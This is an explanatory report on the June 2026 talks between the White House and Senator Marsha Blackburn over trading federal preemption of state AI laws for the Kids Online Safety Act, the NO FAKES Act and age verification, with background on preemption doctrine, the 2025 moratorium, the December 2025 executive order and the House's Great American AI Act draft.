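# The June 2026 White House Offer to Trade State AI Preemption for Federal Online Safety Laws

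## Federal preemption and the attempts before June 2026

In June 2026, President Donald Trump's administration and Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, negotiated over a package of federal laws on artificial intelligence (AI) and online safety. The package would override some state AI laws. In return, Congress would enact the Kids Online Safety Act, which would make online platforms protect minors from certain harms; the NO FAKES Act, which would give people a federal right over computer-generated replicas of their voice and likeness; and a requirement that companies verify users' ages. The negotiators published no agreed text that month, so much of the argument that followed was about what earlier bills contained.

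*Preemption* is the displacement of state law by federal law. Republicans in Washington had wanted it for AI since at least May 2025. They had tried to pass it through a budget bill and a defense bill, and Trump had issued an executive order, but none of this had produced a statute.

### How federal law displaces state law

The Supremacy Clause of the Constitution makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land", so a state law that conflicts with it gives way. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a Congressional Research Service primer for Congress, illustrates such a conflict with an example from the Supreme Court. If Congress forbids the sale of avocados with more than 7% oil and a state forbids the sale of avocados with less than 8%, nobody can sell an avocado in that state without breaking one of the two laws, so the state law is preempted.

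This is *conflict preemption*, in the form that lawyers call impossibility. Courts also find a conflict when a seller could obey both laws but the state's rule gets in the way of what Congress was trying to achieve. If the avocado rules were instead both minimums, 7% federal and 8% state, a grower could obey both by selling fruit at 8% or above. The state's rule would survive if Congress meant its 7% only as a *floor*, which states may exceed, but not if Congress also meant it as a *ceiling*.

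Judges often have to guess which. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a plaintiff argued that the carmaker had been negligent under state law in leaving out a driver's airbag. Federal regulators had let carmakers choose among several kinds of restraint, and the Supreme Court rejected the claim because the regulators had wanted that variety, partly to keep costs down and let drivers get used to airbags gradually. In 2011 the Court allowed a claim about rear seatbelts to proceed. Federal rules had given carmakers a choice there too, but the justices found that offering it had not been a significant federal goal.

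In both car cases the preemption at issue was *implied*: the judges inferred it from the purpose of the federal scheme. Preemption is *express* when Congress writes a clause saying which state laws it displaces. That removes some of the guesswork, though the wording of the clause then matters a great deal, as two examples from the primer show:

- Under the federal meat inspection law, states may not impose requirements "in addition to, or different than" the federal ones. The Supreme Court used that phrase to strike down California slaughterhouse rules, even though slaughterhouses could have followed both sets.
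- Under the federal railroad safety law, states may regulate until a federal rule is "covering the subject matter". The Court read this narrowly. Federal speed limits blocked state claims that a train had gone too fast, but federal rules on crossings did not block claims that a crossing lacked adequate warning devices, because those rules did not "substantially subsume" that subject.

The railroad case is relevant because Blackburn's office described its plan in 2026 as *subject-matter preemption*, meaning that states may not legislate on the subjects the federal package covers. The number of state laws such a clause removes depends on how broadly a court defines the subject.

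A ban on state regulation of a whole subject goes further than conflict preemption. If Congress bars states from regulating avocado oil, even a state rule that agrees with the federal one is void. Courts sometimes infer such a ban when no clause states it, as they have for nuclear safety and the registration of foreign nationals. They call this field preemption. Congress can limit any of these forms of preemption with a *savings clause*, a list of state laws that survive. Courts have at times presumed that Congress does not mean to displace the states' traditional powers over health, safety and welfare unless it says so clearly. Adkins and colleagues warn that the Supreme Court has applied this presumption inconsistently, and since 2016 lower courts have disagreed over whether it applies to express preemption clauses.

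Under a *moratorium*, Congress forbids states to make or enforce laws on a subject for a fixed number of years, whether or not it puts federal rules in their place. In the avocado market, for example, Congress could bar states from regulating oil content for ten years without setting a limit of its own. Buyers would then have no federal rule, whereas ordinary preemption usually leaves them with one.

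### What a bill needs in the Senate

A bill normally goes first to a committee, which holds a *markup*, a session where members debate and amend the text and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber. On the Senate floor, any senator can prolong debate, and ending debate on an ordinary bill takes 60 of the 100 votes. Republicans held 53 seats in the Congress elected in 2024, so a preemption bill backed by every Republican still needed seven more votes. Leaders can skip most of these steps by asking for *unanimous consent*, which passes a bill immediately unless a senator objects.

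Budget reconciliation lets the Senate pass certain tax and spending bills with a simple majority instead of 60 votes. But senators can have any provision struck out if it has no real effect on the federal budget, and it is not obvious that a ban on state AI laws would have such an effect.

### The moratorium of 2025

House Republicans tried reconciliation anyway. In May 2025 they passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a large tax and spending bill that included a ten-year ban on states and local governments enforcing their own regulation of AI models and systems. To give the ban a budgetary effect, Republicans on the Senate Commerce Committee, led by Ted Cruz of Texas, changed it to require states to hold off regulating AI if they wanted a share of $500 million in new funds from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), which pays for internet connections in poorly served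 areas. Opponents feared that the wording also put at risk the much larger BEAD sums that Washington had already promised.

On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the decade-long moratorium, on an amendment led by Blackburn. *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026) calls the decision "a clear rejection" of the effort to impose it. That is fair, but the margin overstates the opposition. Cruz himself voted to remove the provision after a compromise with Blackburn collapsed. The moratorium also came with no federal AI rules, so the vote is weak evidence of how senators would have voted on preemption with federal protections attached. Hung also attributes the episode to persistent pressure to centralize authority, and the next attempt came within five months.

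The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, reported in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* that by 17 November 2025 House Republican leaders were considering adding preemption to the annual defense bill. Congress passes that bill every year, so it can carry proposals that might not pass alone. Trump wrote the same month that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" instead of 50 state regimes. Congress left preemption out of the final defense bill, and Trump turned to executive action.

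### The executive order of December 2025

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), consists mostly of instructions to federal agencies:

- The Attorney General was to set up, within 30 days, a task force with the sole job of challenging state AI laws in court.
- The Secretary of Commerce was to publish, within 90 days, an evaluation identifying "onerous" state AI laws. States with such laws would lose access to part of their BEAD money, the funds not meant for building networks, as far as federal law allowed.
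- All departments were to consider whether they could withhold discretionary grants from states with conflicting AI laws, unless those states agreed not to enforce them while the money flowed.
- The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state rules.
- The Federal Trade Commission was to explain when its existing ban on deceptive business practices preempts state laws that make AI models alter "truthful outputs".
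- Two White House advisers were to draft a proposal for Congress.

The executive order could not repeal any state law. The Supremacy Clause puts the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties above state law, and a president's instructions to federal agencies are none of those. An agency's regulation can preempt state law, but only where Congress has given the agency the power to make it. So the order worked indirectly. Government lawyers could ask judges to strike a law down, and officials could make it expensive for a state to keep one, but the law stayed in force until a court or the state itself acted. Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push to Override State* (2026) warned that the administration's likely legal theories "may face significant obstacles in court". One obstacle was that a state law can be preempted for conflicting with federal law only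 if there is a federal rule it conflicts with, and Congress had enacted very few on AI.

The agencies were also slow. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) counted only one of the initiatives due by 11 March 2026 as on time, the Justice Department's task force, which dates from 9 January. The White House also put direct pressure on states. *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026), an update from MultiState, which tracks state bills, describes the White House pressing Republican allies in Florida and Utah.

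The order's exception for child safety laws applies only to the proposal for Congress in section 8, so the common description of the order as exempting those laws is only partly right. Under that section, the two advisers could not propose preempting otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, on computing and data center infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), or on a state's own purchase and use of AI. The sections on lawsuits and funding contain no such exception, so as far as the text goes, the task force could sue over a child safety law.

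State legislators still seem to have taken comfort from the exception. MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws* reported that states were turning to rules for companion chatbots, AI programs that users talk to as they would to a friend, as "a safer path forward". Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, found that 14 states enacted such or similar laws in the first half of 2026, eight under full Republican control and six under full Democratic control. In 2025 only California and New York had done so. Brennen, who directs a technology policy center at New York University, thinks the order may have discouraged state legislation less because it showed which subjects looked safe, though he adds that child safety would probably have drawn attention anyway.

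### The White House framework of March 2026

On 20 March 2026, the White House published its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), four pages of recommendations to Congress in seven parts. In the last part, the administration asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens". It said states should not regulate AI development, which it regards as inherently interstate and tied to foreign policy and national security. It also said they should not unduly burden people who use AI for something that would be lawful without it, or penalize developers when a third party uses a model to break the law.

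Three kinds of state law would survive. States could still enforce laws of general applicability against AI companies and users, including laws that protect children and consumers and prevent fraud. They would keep their zoning powers over where AI infrastructure goes. They could also set rules for their own use of AI, such as in policing or schools.

The exception for children was less clear in the framework than in the December order, which had protected state laws on "child safety protections" without qualification. In the framework, the White House asked Congress not to preempt states' "generally applicable laws protecting children", and gave the example of bans on child sexual abuse material, which would apply even to AI-generated images. A state law written specifically for chatbots is not generally applicable in any ordinary sense. The phrase "particular laws to protect children",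 in the part on preemption, might exempt such a law, or it might refer only to particular laws that are generally applicable. The difference mattered because states were busy passing chatbot laws.

Several parts of the later offer were already in the framework. The White House recommended "age-assurance" rules for AI services that minors are likely to use. Age assurance means any method of establishing or estimating a user's age, and the White House's example, a parent's attestation, is one of the least demanding. It also suggested that Congress consider federal protection against unauthorized digital replicas, with exceptions for parody, satire and news reporting. But it opposed "open-ended liability" and any new federal body to make rules for AI.

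According to the law firm Alston & Bird, Blackburn had released a much longer draft bill two days earlier. The White House did not attach its framework to a bill. In *Trump AI plan urges Congress to overrule states* (2026), Axios judged that even a Republican-controlled Congress would find it "incredibly hard" to pass anything like the framework, because the disagreements did not follow party lines.

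### How much the states were legislating

The administration based its case on the volume of state activity. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, often cited 1,200 bills, but the total varies by source and by the definition of an AI bill.

MultiState's public tracker, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, has the longest series of figures. The Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026) cites another tracker, kept by the National Conference of State Legislatures. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026, chatbots, kids, and high-risk* (2026), from the startup advocacy group Engine, gives a total for the 2026 sessions. Brennen's center keeps its own tally of enacted laws.

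| Count | Period | Bills introduced | Laws enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiState | 2024 | 635 | 99 |
| MultiState | 2025 | 1,208 | 145 |
| Brennen | 2025 | – | 159 |
| State legislatures' tracker, cited by the Free State Foundation | 2026, to 20 March | more than 800 | – |
| Engine | 2026 sessions | more than 1,500 | – |
| Brennen | 2026, to 1 July | – | 109 |

These totals are a poor measure of the burden on companies. MultiState's count of "AI-related" bills includes those that set up study committees, fund AI education, deal with self-driving cars or aim to encourage AI. The Institute for Family Studies (2026), a conservative group that disputes the administration's account, examined an earlier MultiState count of 136 laws enacted in 2025 and found that only 26 directly regulated AI companies. Industry groups answer that inconsistency among state laws is a bigger problem than their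 number. Engine points out that a startup with users in a dozen states can face a dozen different sets of obligations. *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026) reported that the Computer & Communications Industry Association was still making the same complaint in December 2026.

Federal pressure may have slowed the states a little. By 1 July 2026 they had enacted 109 AI laws, compared with 121 by the same date in 2025, but the number of states enacting any had dropped from 39 to 29. Ten of the 21 states that had enacted none were still in session. Brennen found no simple pattern of Republican states, or states with more broadband money at stake, holding back.

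### The position on 1 June 2026

At the start of June, Congress had passed no law broadly preempting state AI laws. The executive order remained in effect and had a litigation task force, but some of its deadlines had been missed. The framework was still a list of recommendations, and Blackburn's text was still a discussion draft. The states had mostly given up on broad AI codes and were writing narrower laws. In a mid-June Associated Press article, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging*, Levy (2026) reported that they were concentrating on chatbots and children, employers' use of AI, and what developers must do to prevent a catastrophe, while Congress had stalled. Republicans were still seven votes short of 60 in the Senate, and Blackburn had led the opposition when senators last voted on blocking state AI laws.

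## What the White House and Blackburn were negotiating in June 2026

Within a week, on Monday 8 June, Axios reported that Blackburn was herself negotiating a form of preemption. *White House, Hill relaunch effort to block state AI laws* reported that she was leading talks in which the White House wanted Congress to override some state AI laws and would in exchange support several technology bills that members of Congress had been pushing. The White House had lacked her support in its last attempt, and Axios said it would be key to passing anything.

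### The account from Blackburn's office

The firmest evidence about the package is a statement by Blackburn's spokesperson, Audrey Cook, who spoke on the record for one of the two negotiating parties. Cook said the senator was "spearheading the negotiation with the White House to finalize legislative text". She listed three federal measures that the text would include:

- The Senate version of the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA). This version gives platforms a *duty of care* toward minors, a legal duty to take reasonable steps to prevent specified harms. The House version has no such duty.
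- The NO FAKES Act.
- "Age verification requirements". Cook did not name a bill.

Cook also said the preemption would not be "blanket preemption of all laws regulating AI or child safety". In a longer version of her statement, which Politico published later that week in *White House's new push to block state AI laws* (2026), she said the plan would only stop states "from legislating on the same subject matter addressed in the package". This is the basis for calling Blackburn's plan subject-matter preemption. But Cook was describing a plan, and a court would have to interpret whatever clause Congress enacted.

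In *The plan to trade kids' safety rules for AI preemption*, Zweifel-Keegan, who runs the Washington office of the privacy professionals' association IAPP, counted four priorities in Blackburn's AI policy: children, creators, communities, and what she sees as AI models' censorship of conservative views. Cook's statement covered the first three, but Zweifel-Keegan found no mention of censorship in the reporting on the talks.

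### The meetings of 8 June

On the day the Axios report came out, White House officials met representatives of four advocacy groups and, separately, several technology companies. The Washington Post first reported the meeting with the advocates, and Politico first reported the meetings with the companies.

Five people familiar with the negotiations described the advocates' meeting to Politico anonymously, and one participant, Jon Schweppe of the American Principles Project, spoke on the record. The other groups at the meeting were the Ethics and Public Policy Center, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, and the Rape, Abuse & Incest National Network. Zweifel-Keegan describes them as conservative, except for the last, which is nonpartisan.

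The White House sent Michael Kratsios, the director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Ryan Baasch, the deputy director of the National Economic Council. Politico also reported that representatives attended from the offices of Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Melania Trump, the first lady. The conservative news site the Daily Signal later identified them as Walker Barrett, an adviser to Wiles, and Sarah Gesiriech, the first lady's policy director.

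According to Politico's sources, the officials asked whether the groups would support a package containing KOSA and the App Store Accountability Act, a bill by Senator Mike Lee of Utah that would make app stores and app developers verify users' ages. They also asked about preempting some state laws on children's online safety. Schweppe said the officials presented this as "a baseline", with more to be added in negotiation. The advocates immediately asked them to add the GUARD Act, a federal bill to protect minors from AI chatbots, or something like it. Schweppe thought the officials were receptive.

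Much less is known about the meetings with companies. Three people told Politico that officials had asked the companies about pairing a child safety package with preemption, but only one named Apple, Meta, Google and xAI as attendees. The companies either declined to comment or did not respond. They were unlikely to agree on this package, since Meta supports the App Store Accountability Act and Apple and Google oppose it. Axios had also reported that the White House would meet AI companies that week, but to discuss how to set benchmarks under an executive order on AI and cybersecurity that Trump had signed days earlier.

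### The five points

The most detailed account of the White House's proposal appeared nine days after the meetings, in the Daily Signal article *Republicans Face Last Chance Before Midterms to Protect Kids From Online Threats* (Mitchell, 2026). Mitchell reported that the officials had given the advocates five points: one about KOSA, two about preempting state AI laws, and two about app stores and app developers. Mitchell attributed this to "sources familiar with the meeting" but did not say how many.

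The package would preempt state laws that conflicted with KOSA or the App Store Accountability Act, which is ordinary conflict preemption. But it would also preempt state child safety laws much more broadly. This included all state protections for social media users, such as age verification and parental consent rules, as well as the states' own versions of the GUARD Act.

The chatbot laws are the only ones on Mitchell's list that are specifically about AI. A state rule that a 14-year-old needs a parent's permission to open a social media account, for example, applies whether or not the platform uses AI. So although nearly everyone described the talks as being about state AI laws, this version of the proposal was aimed mainly at state laws on children's use of the internet. Schweppe's account to Politico supports that reading. He said the advocates came away feeling that the White House proposal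 would override most of the states' child safety rules for technology.

The five points are also hard to reconcile with Cook's statement. If the federal package preempted state laws only on the subjects it addressed, state chatbot laws should have survived unless the package covered chatbots. The package presented on 8 June apparently had no chatbot bill, since the advocates were asking for one. The officials may have expected to add the GUARD Act later, taken a wider opening position than Blackburn's, or read "subject matter" so broadly that online child safety counted as a single subject, but the reporting does not establish which.

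The accounts also differ on the NO FAKES Act. Blackburn's office named it as part of the package, and two anonymous sources told Mitchell the same, but it does not appear among the five points or in Politico's account of the advocates' meeting. It may be missing only because these groups had come to talk about children. The White House had suggested federal protection against unauthorized digital replicas in its March framework, but the evidence that it had accepted this particular bill is weaker than the evidence for KOSA or the app store bill.

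Cook mentioned only "requirements" for app store age verification, whereas Politico's and Mitchell's sources both named Lee's bill. Of all the measures, the sourcing is strongest for Senate KOSA, although mention of the Senate version specifically comes mainly from Blackburn's office and Mitchell's sources.

The scope of the preemption remained unclear all month. Politico reported that it was unresolved whether the White House wanted to block a wide range of state AI rules or only state action on narrow issues such as checking the ages of social media users. Daniel Cochrane, a technology scholar at the Institute for Family Studies, told Mitchell on the record that some people in the White House wanted "a maximalist approach to preemption". On 24 June, Axios reported in *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026), citing unnamed sources, that factions within the White House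 were divided over the scope. In July, a sympathetic opinion article in The Daily Signal, *If Congress Wants One National Standard for Online Child Safety* (2026), took the clause to be conflict preemption, which would leave the states more room than the plan Cook described.

### Whether there was an offer

The term "offer" comes from a headline in The Next Web, *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety*. A White House official, speaking anonymously, instead told Politico that the meetings were "pre-decisional" and meant "to gather feedback from stakeholders". The official said that "nothing was agreed to" and that the White House had no position on the proposals discussed.

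Other accounts make the administration sound more committed. Schweppe said the bills presented on 8 June were "the core that the White House wanted to promote". Biometric Update's *White House, Senate revive push to block state AI laws* relayed reports that the White House offices at the meeting had expressed support for KOSA and the App Store Accountability Act. These accounts are compatible with the official's. Officials often promote a proposal in private to find out who would back it before the president commits himself, and the denial of a formal position does not rule that out.

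The White House made an offer only in the informal sense. It was exploring whether to support these bills in exchange for preemption, but there were no fixed terms that Blackburn or anyone else could have accepted. The White House could not enact the bills itself, but its support might win over reluctant Republicans. Mitchell's article shows how easily an informal offer can be confused with a firm one. It opens by referring to Blackburn's "deal with the White House" and later reports an official saying that the meeting with advocates had produced no agreement.

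Mitchell's sources had expected Trump to comment on the package early in the week of 15 June, but by the 17th the White House had still not taken a public position. The closest thing to one came a week later, when Blackburn told Axios she was grateful that the White House "has signaled its support for the duty of care", the most disputed part of KOSA. Her statement is on the record, but it is her own description of what the White House signaled, and she had an interest in making the talks look advanced.

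### The three-year figure and the Great American AI Act

On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a separate proposal, the Great American AI Act. It would block state AI regulation for three years, formally establish a Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and make certain developers address risks before releasing models. The Next Web mistakenly attributed all three provisions to Blackburn's package.

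The confusion comes from The Next Web's summary of the Axios report. Axios mentions the House proposal for contrast and then lists what "that bill" would do. The Next Web repeats the list in nearly the same words but attributes it to Blackburn's package. It also dates the Senate's 99 to 1 vote to "earlier this year", though the vote took place in July 2025. None of the June reports from Axios, Politico or the Daily Signal gives a time limit for the preemption that Blackburn was negotiating.

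*Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), from Congressman Jay Obernolte's office, presents the House proposal as a draft for public comment, to be revised before formal introduction. The draft mainly covers *frontier* models, the most advanced AI systems. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish plans for handling catastrophic risks. The draft defines these as foreseeable and material risks of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage.

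The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* sets out how the government would enforce this. Large developers would have to hire auditors licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and report serious safety incidents to the center within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone was at imminent risk of death or serious injury. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. The center already exists inside the Commerce Department, so "establish" means giving it a basis in statute. It would also get more money. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) compares the proposed $100 million a year with a current appropriation of $15 million.

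In return, states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that development means what a developer does before deploying a model. This preemption would lapse after three years unless Congress renewed it. According to the law firm, the duties to publish safety plans and undergo audits would lapse under the same condition.

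| | June package | Great American AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Blackburn, in talks with the White House | Obernolte and Trahan, joined by two more Republicans and two more Democrats |
| Text | None public in June | 269-page discussion draft |
| State laws displaced | Laws on the subjects the package covers, according to Blackburn's office; a wider set of child safety laws, according to Mitchell's sources | Laws specifically regulating the development of AI models |
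| Duration | None reported | Three years, unless renewed |
| Given in return | Senate KOSA, the NO FAKES Act and age verification | Federal safety plans, audits and incident reports for frontier developers, and protection for whistleblowers |

Besides the time limit, the two proposals differ in which state laws they would displace. The House draft would displace state rules about building models but leave alone most rules about how companies offer them to the public. DLA Piper expects state laws on companion chatbots to survive it. Under the White House's five points, those chatbot laws would be among the first displaced, while nothing on Mitchell's list would affect California's or New York's safety laws for frontier developers. Merging the two proposals would suggest that Blackburn's package threatened both kinds of law. Nobody had reported that, though the faction Cochrane described would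 presumably have welcomed it.

The scope of the House draft is also unclear. Trahan's office wrote that the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California and New York and a similar Illinois measure, and would "preempt" a California law on disclosing training data. Roll Call noted that the draft itself does not distinguish between federalizing and preempting. The Future of Privacy Forum warned in *Frontier AI Goes Federal* that many state laws do not neatly separate development from deployment. A chatbot law that makes a company change how it trains its model could count as regulating either one. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) found no consensus on which state laws the draft would displace. No existing preemption law uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so courts would have no firm precedent to follow.

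Bullock, who works on AI safety law, still considers the House draft the best federal framework for frontier AI proposed so far, though he opposes passing it with its preemption clause as written. The House Democratic Commission on AI came out against the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, complained to Roll Call that it turned the existing floor of state law into "a federal ceiling". The White House was not an obvious supporter either. *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (Axios, 2026) described it as skeptical of strict requirements on companies. When the talks with Blackburn became public four days later, Axios took them as a sign that this Congress was unlikely to use the House draft to set AI policy.

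### The rest of June

While Blackburn worked on her text, the House was advancing a different child safety package, the Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act, or KIDS Act. In the week of the White House meetings, staff for Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Frank Pallone, its senior Democrat, began negotiating over the bill. Zweifel-Keegan, citing the Washington Post, thought this might be the most promising development of the week.

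Meta then changed its position on KOSA. In a 17 June statement quoted in The Nexus of Privacy's *KOSA, the KIDS Act, AI, Bad Internet Bills*, the digital rights group Fight for the Future dated the change to the previous day and linked it to the reports that the White House was packaging KOSA with preemption and the app store bill. The change alarmed some KOSA supporters. One advocate who had worked on the bill told Mitchell that a version Meta could accept might not be worth having.

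On 17 June, Mitchell reported that Blackburn would soon introduce her bill. By then, conservative family groups were lobbying to add the GUARD Act, along with the SCREEN Act, which would require pornography sites to verify users' ages. Some child safety advocates were withholding their endorsement until they could read the preemption clause.

A week later the bill had still not appeared, and Axios reported that the talks were proving difficult. Meanwhile, on 23 June, the House committee had settled its version of the KIDS Act, which did not include a duty of care. The leaders of the Senate Judiciary Committee, Republican Chuck Grassley and Democrat Dick Durbin, wanted to use the annual defense bill to pass measures on sexually explicit deepfakes and child sexual abuse material. These measures did not depend on a deal over state AI laws.

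On a press call on 26 June, Democratic senators Richard Blumenthal and Maria Cantwell objected that the KIDS Act, the House's child safety package, dropped the duty of care and covered fewer platforms than the Senate bill (Casper, 2026, *Democratic Senators Oppose ‘Weak’ House Kids Online Safety Act*). The House passed it on 29 June. Blackburn and Blumenthal, who wrote the Senate version of KOSA together, called the result "a pale imitation of Big Tech accountability" (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2026, *Blackburn & Blumenthal Statement on House Passage of the KIDS Act*). The House bill lacked the duty of care that Blackburn was asking the White House to support.

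## The case for the trade: the White House and the technology companies

No official made a full public argument for trading child safety laws for preemption. Its parts are in the December executive order, the March framework, articles by business groups, and the account Jon Schweppe gave of his meeting at the White House. Together they amount to this:

1. AI products cross state lines, so one state's rules affect companies and customers in all the others.
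2. Differing state rules raise costs and slow development, most of all for small firms.
3. The United States is competing with China over AI and cannot afford the delay, so it needs one national rule.
4. A preemption bill cannot get 60 votes in the Senate on its own.
5. A child safety package can, and preemption can pass along with it.

The argument also depends on the technology companies accepting the trade. They had asked for preemption, and they would bear most of the new federal duties Congress enacted in return.

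### One national market

The White House had a fair point in March when it called AI development "inherently interstate." A developer trains a large model once, at great expense, and offers the same model everywhere. If one state makes the developer train it differently, customers in the other 49 get the altered model too, even where legislators rejected the same rule. It is reasonable to say that Congress should make such decisions.

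The interstate argument is weaker for the laws that the White House reportedly wanted to displace in June, which mostly concerned children's use of social media and chatbots. A social network can ask for a parent's permission in one state and not in the next. It must pay for a way to tell where its users are, but it does not have to build a second product. The argument fits the states' safety laws for frontier developers much better, but those were not among the reported targets.

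Competition with China comes up in nearly every version of the case. In the December order, as quoted by the law firm Proskauer, Trump's stated aim was to strengthen the country's "global AI dominance" by keeping national regulation light. Fortune's January commentary *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026) contrasted American founders, who struggle with contradictory state rules, with Chinese companies, which work under a single national framework. But it conceded that Beijing's approach is "hardly a model of light-touch regulation". If Chinese companies thrive under strict but uniform rules, their example gives Congress a reason to adopt a single rule but not to make it light. It could even support the trade, since it suggests that companies can live with new federal duties if those duties are the same everywhere.

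### What differing state laws cost

The cost argument is most convincing for small firms. The Fortune commentary says large companies can pay for legal teams in many jurisdictions and have the political connections to influence new rules, so differing rules are a manageable expense for them. A startup has neither advantage. Engine, the startup group, had made a similar argument about firms with users in a dozen states.

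Several organizations have tried to put a number on the cost, all of them sympathetic to business.

The most ambitious figure comes from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which estimated in late 2025 that preempting state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion from 2026 through 2035. CCIA lobbies for Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to CFO Dive, which breaks the figure down into $561 billion in extra tax receipts and $39 billion in cheaper government purchasing. The tax figure depends on forecasts of how much AI will add to the economy. CCIA cites estimates by Vanguard, Goldman Sachs and McKinsey that imply an extra $2.9 trillion to $5.3 trillion in annual output by 2035, and one from Penn Wharton of around $660 billion, about an eighth of the highest. These forecasts cover AI's total contribution, but the dispute is over how much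 of that contribution state laws would prevent.

Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, cites a narrower projection for Colorado. In 2024 the state passed a broad law on algorithmic discrimination, and the Common Sense Institute (2025), a free-enterprise research group, projected that the law would reduce employment in Colorado by 40,000 jobs and output by $7 billion. The institute published this projection ten months before the law was then due to take effect. It assumes large knock-on effects, estimating that each new tech job supports 2.67 jobs in other industries. At that ratio, losing about 11,000 tech jobs would bring the total loss to 40,000.

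In Florida, the free-market James Madison Institute estimated that requiring residents to comply with stringent AI regulations would reduce economic activity by $38 billion a year for a decade. This study is closer to the interstate argument because it considers other states' rules as well as Florida's.

Still, these are mainly estimates of what *strict* rules cost, and the case for preemption is supposed to be about *differing* rules. Crenshaw describes the Chamber's own analysis as an attempt to work out the cost of "imposing comprehensive AI regulations nationwide", or the cost of one uniform rule. If Colorado's law is as expensive as the Common Sense Institute projects, a federal copy of it would do the same damage in every state, even though it would be just as uniform as a light federal law. A better test would compare what similar firms spend under one demanding law with what they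 spend under several that conflict, which none of these estimates does.

Some evidence also suggests that state laws differ less than the word "patchwork" implies. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative American Enterprise Institute, found that the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois all cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Legislators also planned for a federal law. According to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026), all three laws let a developer meet certain state obligations by following a federal standard instead, if its requirements are substantially equivalent. These provisions would remove some duplication without preemption, but they have limited use until there is a federal standard to follow. They also do little for startups, few of which build the most powerful models.

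The industry's growth is weaker evidence against the cost argument, but it does count against the more dramatic versions. Fortune's commentary warns that when compliance costs more than development, innovation "stops altogether" or moves abroad. Yet Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Should Have a Single Rule Book to Follow* (2025), an editorial in favor of a national rule, concedes that the industry is thriving by most measures and had attracted about $150 billion in private investment by 2024. State lawmakers were already introducing hundreds of AI bills a year by then. Most never became law, and investment might have been higher without them, but it had not stopped.

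The cost to small firms is probably real, which is a respectable reason for Congress to write a common rule where state laws actually conflict. But nobody has measured that cost well, so it does not justify the specific sums that trade groups attach to preemption.

### How child safety was supposed to bring 60 votes

Schweppe described the political side of the argument to Politico. In *White House's new push to block state AI laws*, he said officials "understand that a robust kid safety package is how you get to preemption" and were looking for a combination that "could actually get 60 votes". Schweppe is an outside advocate who wanted the child safety laws, so this is his reading of the officials' motives. But it fits what they did, and Zweifel-Keegan independently described the same strategy of tying the administration's own goal to what Republicans in both chambers cared about most in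 technology policy.

The voting record made the trade look sensible. The Senate had passed KOSA by 91 to 3 in 2024, according to a Reuters report carried by Insurance Journal (2026), and Senate leaders of both parties backed the reintroduced bill. A year after the KOSA vote, senators rejected the AI moratorium by 99 to 1. Mitchell also reported that 83% of Americans supported app store age checks in a poll that Schweppe's own organization commissioned.

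The administration also had reasons to hurry. In March, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, confirmed to an interviewer that the goal was to have Congress send Trump a bill in 2026, and as fast as possible, according to Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift*. By June, officials were telling people involved that children's online safety was a top legislative priority before the November elections, one person familiar with the message told Bloomberg, whose report The Star published as *Children’s online safety bill gains traction in US Congress* (2026). If so, the White House wanted credit for child safety as well as a way to pass preemption.

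KOSA's popularity is weak evidence that the bill would be popular with preemption attached. The 91 senators who voted for it in 2024 did not have to accept preemption of state AI laws in exchange. Even Schweppe, who thought White House involvement had greatly improved the odds, did not know whether Democrats would vote for any package that included preemption, or whether Republicans would support one that left it out.

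The House answered part of his question within weeks. POLITICO's *Kids safety package wins House approval* reported that the KIDS Act, which the House passed on 29 June, did not preempt state AI laws and allowed states to adopt stronger protections for children. A child safety bill could therefore pass the Republican-controlled House without preemption, whereas preemption on its own had repeatedly failed. The White House had little to offer members who would be content with the House bill. It had more to offer those who, like Blackburn, wanted a duty of care, because Republicans were divided over that requirement. When a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable in March for making addictive products, Representative Kat Cammack of Florida played down the verdict as "more of a level-setter". Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri called it "hugely significant" and demanded a ban on AI chatbots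 for minors.

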